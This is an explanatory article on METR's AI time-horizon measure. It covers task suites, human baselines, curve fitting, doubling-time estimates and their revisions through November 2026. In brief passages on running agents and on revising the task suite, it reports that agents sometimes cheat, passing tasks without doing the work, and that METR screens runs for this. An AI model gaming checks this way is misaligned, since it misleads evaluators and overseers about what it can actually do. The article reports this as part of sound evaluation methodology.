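# How fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing, and whether evaluation keeps pace

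## What a time horizon and a doubling time measure

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the same task. The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The doubling time is how long it takes for the horizon of the best available models to double. METR estimates it by plotting the horizons of leading models, which have risen steeply, against their release dates and fitting a line. Much of the public argument about the speed of AI progress now depends on these two quantities.

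METR devised the measure because benchmark scores are hard to translate into practical terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, and a model's score is normally the percentage it gets right. A rise from 60% to 80% shows that one model beats another on that set, but not which work the better model could take over. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, lists further problems. Many benchmarks consist of artificial exercises with little economic value. Benchmark designers often pick questions that current models get wrong, which skews any comparison with people. Benchmarks also saturate increasingly quickly, meaning that the best models succeed so often that the test no longer tells them apart. Researchers then need a harder test with its own scale, so no single set of percentages covers models from GPT-2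 (OpenAI, 2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025).

By early 2025, models outscored people on many benchmarks but did not reliably help with people's daily work. METR's 2025 post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* offered task length as an explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do some tasks that take experts hours, but it was reliable only on tasks that take them up to a few minutes.

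METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also give it access to their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks AI capabilities across many benchmarks, including some that others run. Its *METR Time Horizons* page takes its figures directly from METR's analysis, so the two organisations' time horizon charts are not independent evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built Inspect, the open-source testing software that METR moved its evaluations to in January 2026 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

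### What goes into the measurement

A language model on its own only produces text. In METR's tests, software called a scaffold lets the model work as an agent by giving it tools, returning the result of each action and letting it continue over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used scaffolds. The score depends on both the model and the scaffold. When METR ran the same tasks on its old and new testing software, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the old and 78 on the new, which METR took as reasonable evidence that the model was somewhat sensitive to its scaffold.

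Every agent attempts the same task suite. The first version held 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues give examples across the full range of task lengths. Picking out the shell script from four files takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

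These durations are the human time of each task. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. These professionals know the field but have never seen the project, so their times are best compared with those of a new hire or a freelancer. On a small set of real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a task with a human time of two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

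AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, and the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). This gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

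The 80% horizon is less independent of the 50% horizon than it looks, because both come from one curve with two adjustable parameters. In a note on limitations that METR (2026) published in January, a main author of the original paper points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very long tasks, because the whole curve changes shape. According to the same note, a 99% horizon can't be measured for now, because that would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones.

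METR's standard suite consists of verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. For example, a computer can test whether the trading program runs thirty times faster with its functions intact. Success in choosing a new research direction, by contrast, is ill-defined and may take years to show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, draws this contrast and connects it with how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because software can score the attempts. This is a problem for test builders because companies can also train on whatever a computer can grade. METR acknowledges in its January note that it is hard to make gradable tasks that do not overestimate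 performance in real use.

Task suites also saturate, which means that too few tasks remain that models fail. In February 2026, a METR progress report (METR, 2026) described even the newly enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Saturation widens the confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The results show that the model is very good, but it failed too few tasks for a precise estimate.

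### From doubling times to yearly factors

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. A time horizon of one hour that doubles every seven months reaches two hours after seven months, four after fourteen and eight after twenty-one. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's time horizon at two seconds and that of o3, released in April 2025, at 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or between eleven and twelve doublings, in a little over six years.

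If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. The table applies this formula to three well-known doubling times from METR's work. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from one hour to 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of human work.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | From one hour to one work-month |
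|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3.3 times | about 11 times | 4 years 4 months |
| 4.3 months | about 7 times | about 48 times | 2 years 8 months |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 100 times | 2 years 3 months |

The seven-month figure is METR's original estimate for models since 2019. The 4.3-month figure comes from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The 3.6-month figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and Faisal (2026) reports it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Because the doubling time is in an exponent, small differences and even rounding noticeably change the yearly growth factor. METR's current estimate for the whole period since 2019 is 196 days, which it rounds to seven months. But 196 days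 is closer to six and a half months, and gives a yearly factor of 3.6 instead of 3.3.

The doubling time describes growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. News reports often describe this growth more broadly. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, says AI becomes "twice as good" about every seven months. METR's January note rejects outright one version of this claim, that doubling the horizon doubles the degree of automation. A better agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more human labour to fix.

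### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are human time, not the time the agent spends working. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running all night on a task that a person would finish in ten minutes would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes, but it completed several tasks that take people more than four hours and failed some much shorter ones. The horizon is therefore not the longest task a model can do, although Epoch AI's page describes it roughly that way.

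A time horizon applies to the kind of work in the suite used to measure it. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by orders of magnitude, and in its January note it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Most jobs also involve other people, knowledge built up over months and goals that no program can score. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's job, even in software.

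The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, many of which the agent always completes or always fails. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore solve about two thirds of the tasks, whereas six attempts would solve 98% if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. The user would also need some way to recognise the successes. METR also warns against assuming that any task shorter than the horizon can be safely delegated, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

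Finally, a long task is more than a collection of short ones. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the problems and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault and the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. It is unclear up to what task length this distinction holds. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* raises the possibility that even very complex problems split into pieces of a year or less, in which case a model with a one-year horizon might be able to solve anything in its field. When METR published its January note, its suite had no tasks that involve working back and forth with a person, and METR concludes in the note that there is no right answer to what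 a three-year horizon would mean.

### Capability, growth and acceleration

How capable models are, how fast their capability grows and whether that growth is speeding up are separate questions. METR's chart is easiest to read with a logarithmic vertical axis, where every doubling takes up the same height. The height of the latest point then shows capability, the slope of the line shows the growth rate, and an upward bend shows that growth is speeding up.

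Estimates of an individual model's time horizon are uncertain. METR first estimated GPT-5's at 137 minutes. On the revised suite of January 2026, the estimate rose to 214 minutes, over 50% higher, with an interval from 117 to 480. Claude Opus 4.5 had an official estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, but according to the January note, it is unclear whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The slope of the trend, which determines the doubling time, is more reliable than the horizons themselves because many errors affect all models alike. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the line would move up without getting steeper. In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's analysis and found that doubling times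 changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Acceleration here means that the doubling time shrinks, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. A horizon that doubles every seven months gains more hours in each period than in the last, but its growth rate is constant. METR's January 2026 figures do suggest acceleration, with doubling times of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. However, the three periods overlap, and the shortest contains the fewest models. A fall "from seven months to four" compares two periods of different length. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. For the years since 2023, the old task suite gave 165 days and the new one gave 131.

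The evidence for a bend in the trend also depends heavily on the longest tasks, because only these can distinguish the newest models from one another. In the January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others would take. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if those estimates are systematically too high or too low, the apparent acceleration of 2025 could be wrong.

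## How METR turns timed tasks into a trend line

Kwa and colleagues calculate a doubling time in six steps. They choose the tasks, time people on them, run AI agents on the same tasks, fit a curve to each model's results, read a time horizon off each curve, and draw a line through the horizons. The first version of the paper appeared in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon. Kwa and colleagues later added o3 for the version published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. This changed some of the numbers but not the method, which METR later used with a larger set of tasks.

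### The 170 tasks

The tasks come from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 of them, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench supplies seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. The remaining 66 are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps of a programmer's work that take a few seconds each.

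One SWAA task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the answer is "credentials.txt". In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher describes a typical task of medium length. The agent gets a spreadsheet file of 50 or 100 rows and has to write 20 or 30 lines of code to process it. An experienced data scientist needs a few minutes, and a junior one perhaps 15 to 30. One of the long tasks, from RE-Bench, gives the agent a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, are in scrambled order. The agent has to restore as much of the model's original performance as it can.

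METR wrote the SWAA tasks because its first attempt at a trend, which used only HCAST and RE-Bench, could not reach back far enough. The shortest HCAST tasks take people about a minute, and models from before 2023 fail nearly all of them. That left two years of data and very wide error bars. The authors of the SWAA tasks wrote all of them before seeing how any model did, so that they could not tune the difficulty to produce a particular trend. The average success rates that Kwa and colleagues report show why the measure needs all three sets:

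| Task set | Tasks | Human time | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | 65% | 98% | 100% |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | 0% | 23% | 58% |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | 0% | 0% | 4% |

SWAA can't distinguish GPT-4 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nor can HCAST distinguish GPT-2 from GPT-3. METR therefore estimates the horizons of the earliest models from SWAA and those of the latest mostly from HCAST, using the time humans take as the common scale. Most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so METR has little data for measuring horizons in between.

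### Timing people

METR calls a timed human attempt a baseline. It used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours of work, and timed each task set differently.

For HCAST, outside professionals worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could catch cheating, including the use of forbidden AI tools. The professionals earned a bonus for completing a task and another for being faster than the other people who tried it. METR then took the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in one hour and a third needs eight, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8, or two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes. The geometric mean suits these data because completion times vary by multiples, and one very slow person would dominate an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also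 found that the geometric mean predicted the models' performance better.

In RE-Bench, by contrast, everyone had eight hours to score as high as possible, so METR fixed the human time at eight hours and used the baselines to set the pass mark. An agent passes if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. These people could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

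METR's staff timed the SWAA tasks in a web application built for the purpose, which ran the clock only while the person read the question and chose an answer. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, too much to accurately time a task that takes two seconds.

METR had no successful baseline for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, so it estimated their times from informal test runs and the times for similar tasks. Rein's example, which he believed was one of these tasks, is an attack on a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint. The agent has to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, which means choosing the right published attack and adapting it.

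Counting only successes leaves out nearly half the attempts, since 286 of the 558 baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that many human failures had little to do with the task. Some people lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged them to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they could expect to earn more. Measured the same way as the models, the human contractors had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Dropping failures probably makes the recorded times too short for hard tasks, where most attempts failed, and this would make the models' horizons too short as well.

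A more basic objection concerns using time to measure difficulty. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so in about the time others need to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, though most people would call the equation harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models already answer science questions that few people can answer, but still fail at errands that need many steps in sequence. By timing people who have the relevant knowledge, METR hopes to measure something closer to the number of steps a task requires. Rein called this an open area, and the MD5 task shows the difficulty, since Rein described it as heavier on expertise than on sequences of actions. Rein's reply seems right about what older benchmarks miss, but it also means that a long horizon reflects the length of the work and indicates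 little about how rare the necessary skill is.

### Running the agents

Most models in the paper used the same simple scaffold, which runs one command at a time until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 had trouble using tools this way, so METR gave them different scaffolds. At each step, the o1 scaffold has the model propose six actions and score each twice, then carries out the action with the highest average score. GPT-2 can't hold enough text to work in any scaffold. METR entered zeros for it on HCAST and RE-Bench, reasoning that the much stronger GPT-3 also scores zero there.

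METR's current procedure, described on its results page, starts with a small development set of tasks. Staff use these to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent on a separate, much larger test set, so that they can't adjust the scaffold to the tasks that count. They do six independent runs per task, or around 1,000 in total, compared with about eight per task in the paper. Every run has a limit on time and on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Too low a limit would understate a model's ability, so METR checks afterwards whether the limit was high enough. In the paper, most models had stopped improving well before they used up their tokens.

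An agent can get a passing score without doing the work, so METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of cheating in the runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

Results also depend on how much effort goes into the scaffold. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to get good performance, and made only minor changes for the other models. They describe their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do.

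METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. Most tasks naturally have only these two outcomes, and the others have a pass mark based on human performance. Partial progress earns no credit, which affects the long tasks most. When the researchers gave partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours, about twice METR's original estimate of 59 minutes. They kept the pass mark because averaging a score of 50% is easier than doing human-level work on 50% of runs.

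### Fitting a curve to each model

At this point METR has, for each model, a list of tasks with a human time and a success rate for each. It summarises the list with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. With *t* for the human time in minutes and *p* for the probability of success, the curve is

logit *p* = *a* − *b* · log₂ *t*

The logit of *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when failure is more likely. The parameter *a* represents the model's overall capability. Each doubling of the human time lowers the logit by *b*, so *b* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

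METR picks the *a* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. Many tasks belong to families of close variants, such as making a small crossword and making a larger one, and a model that can do one variant can often do the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n* in this calculation, so a family of nine tasks has the influence of three unrelated tasks instead of nine.

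METR (2026) restated the model in a March note on the effect of modelling assumptions, and corrected a mistake. The fitting code had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty shortened the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

The approach borrows from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and university tests, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. As Kwa and colleagues explain, each model's horizon then depends only on its own results, whereas under the standard method adding a new model could change the scores of the others. METR's method also gives results in minutes and hours instead of an abstract unit of ability.

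This works only to the extent that human time predicts how hard tasks are for models. On average it does so well, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. But individual tasks can differ greatly from this pattern. In one HCAST task, the agent searches a set of folders for a fact in a named report. METR made a second version with meaningless file names and no name for the report. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact report name given in the instructions, found nothing because the real name was slightly different, and guessed.

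### Reading off the horizon: a worked example

The 50% horizon, *h*, is the human time at which the logit is zero, so log₂ *h* = *a*/*b*. Setting *p* to another success rate and solving for *t* gives the horizon at that rate.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a *b* of 0.6. Since log₂ 120 is about 6.91, *a* is 0.6 × 6.91, or about 4.14. At an 80% success rate the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon. Dividing 120 minutes by 2^2.31, which is about 5, gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

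A one-hour task is one doubling below the horizon, so its logit is 0.6, and that corresponds to a 65% chance of success. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, with a logit of −1.2 and a 23% chance. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

| Human time | Doublings from the 50% horizon | Logit | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −3 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 24 minutes | −2.3 | 1.39 | 80% |
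| 1 hour | −1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | 2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | 3 | −1.8 | 14% |

In this example, the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between four and six for real models. The ratio depends only on *b*, and ratios from four to six correspond to values of *b* from about 0.69 down to 0.54. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a *b* of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

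Our imaginary model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 65% on one-hour tasks to 23% on eight-hour tasks. If its 50% horizon doubled to four hours and *b* stayed the same, those rates would rise to 77% and 35%. Doubling the horizon therefore changes the success rate on a given task by only about 12 percentage points at most lengths that matter here.

The formula gives the example model a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, which falls in the gap between SWAA and HCAST task lengths. Few tasks are near that length, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

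### From horizons to a trend line

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against the model's release date, meaning the day the company first announced it. The NeurIPS version of the paper includes 12 such models. Two of the oldest, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, were no longer available, so METR tested the closest substitutes OpenAI still offered and used the original models' release dates.

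METR then fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If the vertical axis counts doublings, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, and the first version of the paper had 212.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which imitates the effect of having drawn a different sample of tasks. A computer draws task families at random from the real list, with repeats allowed, so some families appear more than once and others drop out. It does the same with the tasks inside each family, and then with the runs of each task. It then computes new horizons and a new trend line from the resampled data. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the doubling times run from 166 to 240 days.

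The computer draws families first because drawing single tasks would count a family of very similar tasks as many independent pieces of evidence, making the interval too narrow.

The interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and how each run turned out, but not for errors in the human times or the choice of models. Kwa and colleagues tested those separately for their forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon, by adding random noise to the task times and resampling the models. Most of the forecast's uncertainty still came from the limited set of tasks and runs. None of these checks can establish whether the tasks resemble real work, and they found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

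### Is the exponential built in?

METR's use of logarithms did not guarantee that it would find exponential growth. Each horizon comes from one model's results and the human times of the tasks, and METR's March note confirms that the calculation treats every model separately. Release dates enter only in the last step, so shuffling them would leave every horizon unchanged but destroy the trend. The horizons could have levelled off after 2022 or risen by the same number of minutes each year. Instead, they multiplied by a similar factor each year because of how the models performed on the tasks.

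Because the curve uses the logarithm of human time, it treats each doubling of task length as making a task harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. A steady doubling of the horizon therefore means a steady rise in the logit on every task, provided *b* stays about the same from model to model. If difficulty rises unevenly with task length, the horizon would speed up and slow down even if models improved steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

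METR compared the exponential trend with a linear one, which adds the same number of minutes every year, and a hyperbolic one, which grows faster and faster and reaches infinity on a definite date. An infinite horizon is conceivable, because an AI that could do every task a human expert can do, however long, would have one by definition. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted far better than either alternative. Its R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, was at least 0.96 in every version of the analysis that Kwa and colleagues tried. They show the linear and hyperbolic fits in a chart but give no numbers for them.

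A linear trend does not fit the measurements. A straight line from GPT-2 (two seconds, February 2019) to o3 (110 minutes, April 2025) gives about 84 minutes for November 2023, but the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released that month had a measured horizon of under nine minutes. Steady doubling between the same end points gives 16 or 17 minutes, which is still too high but much closer.

The case against a *gently* bending curve is much weaker. Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises, and an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and later flattens, but they fitted neither for their main result. A double exponential can always match the data at least as well as an ordinary exponential, which is a special case of it, but with 12 AI models the extra flexibility would mostly fit noise. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like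 an exponential, so without any sign of slowing, nobody can tell where it would level off.

Because the horizons rise by a factor of more than 3,000, a straight line on a logarithmic scale will have a high R² even if the slope changes somewhat. In the paper's data, o3 lay above the long-run line with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if o3 followed the same trend as the other models. Kwa and colleagues took this as a hint that growth had sped up since 2024. But with only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, they could not rule out noise, and they recommended a formal test for a change of slope if later models kept landing above the line.

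## What METR's measurements have shown from 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 212 days (about seven months) since 2019. Adding o3 shortened the estimate to 207 days. METR kept testing new models on the same 170 tasks until November 2025, and the estimate gradually fell to 196 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223. Between March and November, the longest measured horizon rose from about one hour to nearly five. METR described the growth during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend.

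In its March 2025 announcement, METR reported similar but noisier trends when it used only some of its tasks, such as the very short ones, HCAST alone, or the messier ones. The horizon doubled much faster, in under three months, on SWE-bench Verified, an outside benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The human times for those problems were estimates, whereas METR had timed people on most of its own tasks. The difference was an early sign of how much the growth rate depends on the choice of tasks and the source of the human times.

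### Horizons from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6

The table gives 50% horizons in minutes unless otherwise noted, with 95% intervals in brackets. TH1 is the original suite, and TH1.1 is the enlarged suite from January 2026. The two-second figure for GPT-2 comes from Kwa and colleagues, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra, and the rest from METR.

| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
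| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | not retested |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
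| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not tested | about 12 hours (5.3–66 hours) |

Growth rates only make sense within one column, because the two suites give different results. Between the later version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old suite and 89-fold on the new one. Published values for the same model also differ slightly on a single suite. For o3, tdo quotes 92 minutes from METR's GPT-5 report, METR's later data give 94, and the NeurIPS paper gives 110.

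The 80% horizons were much shorter than the 50% horizons and, at least in mid-2025, grew more slowly. On the old suite, o3 and Claude Opus 4 both reached 20 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 25. From o3 to GPT-5, the 80% horizon rose by a quarter, while the 50% horizon rose by about half. One pair of models isn't enough to show that reliability was lagging, especially since both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR regards the two trends as very similar.

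### The new suite of January 2026

By the end of 2025, the best models were succeeding on most of METR's tasks, and the suite had few long ones. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon extended to more than 21 hours, 4.4 times the central estimate. METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, partly to narrow such intervals.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST. They were not included in the original paper but had since passed METR's quality checks. METR removed or revised tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring contained errors, or an agent could easily cheat on them. It also changed the human completion times for 26 of the revised tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell to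 2.3 times the central estimate.

However, METR had timed people on five of these long tasks, down from six. The extra precision at the top of the scale therefore depends on estimates of how long people would take, and the confidence interval doesn't account for errors in those estimates.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this had little effect. When it ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new tasks with both the old and new software, no horizon changed by more than three minutes. METR attributes most of the changes in the table to the tasks and to chance variation between runs.

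These are the doubling times that METR calculated from the two suites, with 95% intervals where it gave them:

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR described progress since 2023 as 20% faster on the new suite. The 20% is the reduction in doubling time, and the number of doublings per year is 26% higher, at 2.8 instead of 2.2.

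### How the same data give both 196 and 131 days

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so its long-run line for TH1.1 uses the old horizons for those three models and the new ones for later models. The early end of the line therefore stayed where it was. The horizons of the latest models rose only modestly, while those of the two GPT-4 versions, in the middle of the line, fell by 35% and 57%.

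A calculation with just three models shows the effect. It assumes steady growth between each pair, so it will not exactly match METR's fitted lines, which use all the leading models.

| Period | Doubling time with TH1 values | Doubling time with TH1.1 values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (February 2019 to March 2023) | 203 days | 222 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 (March 2023 to November 2025) | 172 days | 151 days |
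| GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 (the whole period) | 189 days | 187 days |

Lowering GPT-4's horizon makes growth look slower before 2023 and faster afterward, but barely changes the average. The 196-day figure averages the slower and faster periods, while the 131-day figure covers only the faster one. METR also noted that the long-run data fit a straight line slightly less well than before, as one would expect if the growth rate changed.

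METR points out that chance should produce a much smaller drop than the one from 165 to 131 days, even though the new estimate lies inside the old interval of 129 to 211. That interval describes how much the estimate could change with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing them, and it accepts that TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity from TH1. METR considers the new suite better overall, which seems reasonable given the faulty tasks it removed, but part of the drop came from its choice of tasks rather than from changes in AI.

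### Claude Opus 4.6 and the March correction

In mid-January 2026, shortly before METR released TH1.1, Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast AI time horizons for the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra set the median forecast higher, at 24 hours, in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

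The new estimate was surprising, but it is weak evidence about the growth rate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, a doubling time of 196 days would give about 6.9 hours by then, 131 days would give 7.8 hours, and 89 days would give 9.4 hours. All three are inside the new estimate's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

On 3 March METR removed the penalty on steep curves from its fitting code. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The TH1 and TH1.1 values that METR published in January, including those in the tables above, predate the correction.

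A fall of 20% is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Because the correction affected recent models more, it also made growth look slightly slower. If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and GPT-4 lost nothing, the doubling time between them would rise from 151 to 159 days. This small change leaves the difference between the periods before and after 2023 largely intact. The size of the correction matters more as a warning about the measurements themselves, which METR noted were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturated.

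In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, it posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR also named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on the page as recent models without a published horizon. Citing limited capacity, it warned readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

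### The update of November 2026

METR's next major update, the post by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026, covers the capabilities of public models that bear on whether AI is speeding up AI research and development. METR's new suite, TH2, includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. METR had explained in February that it needed longer tasks because most tasks used in the original calculation took its contractors eight hours or less, which was no longer enough to test the best models.

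The update puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

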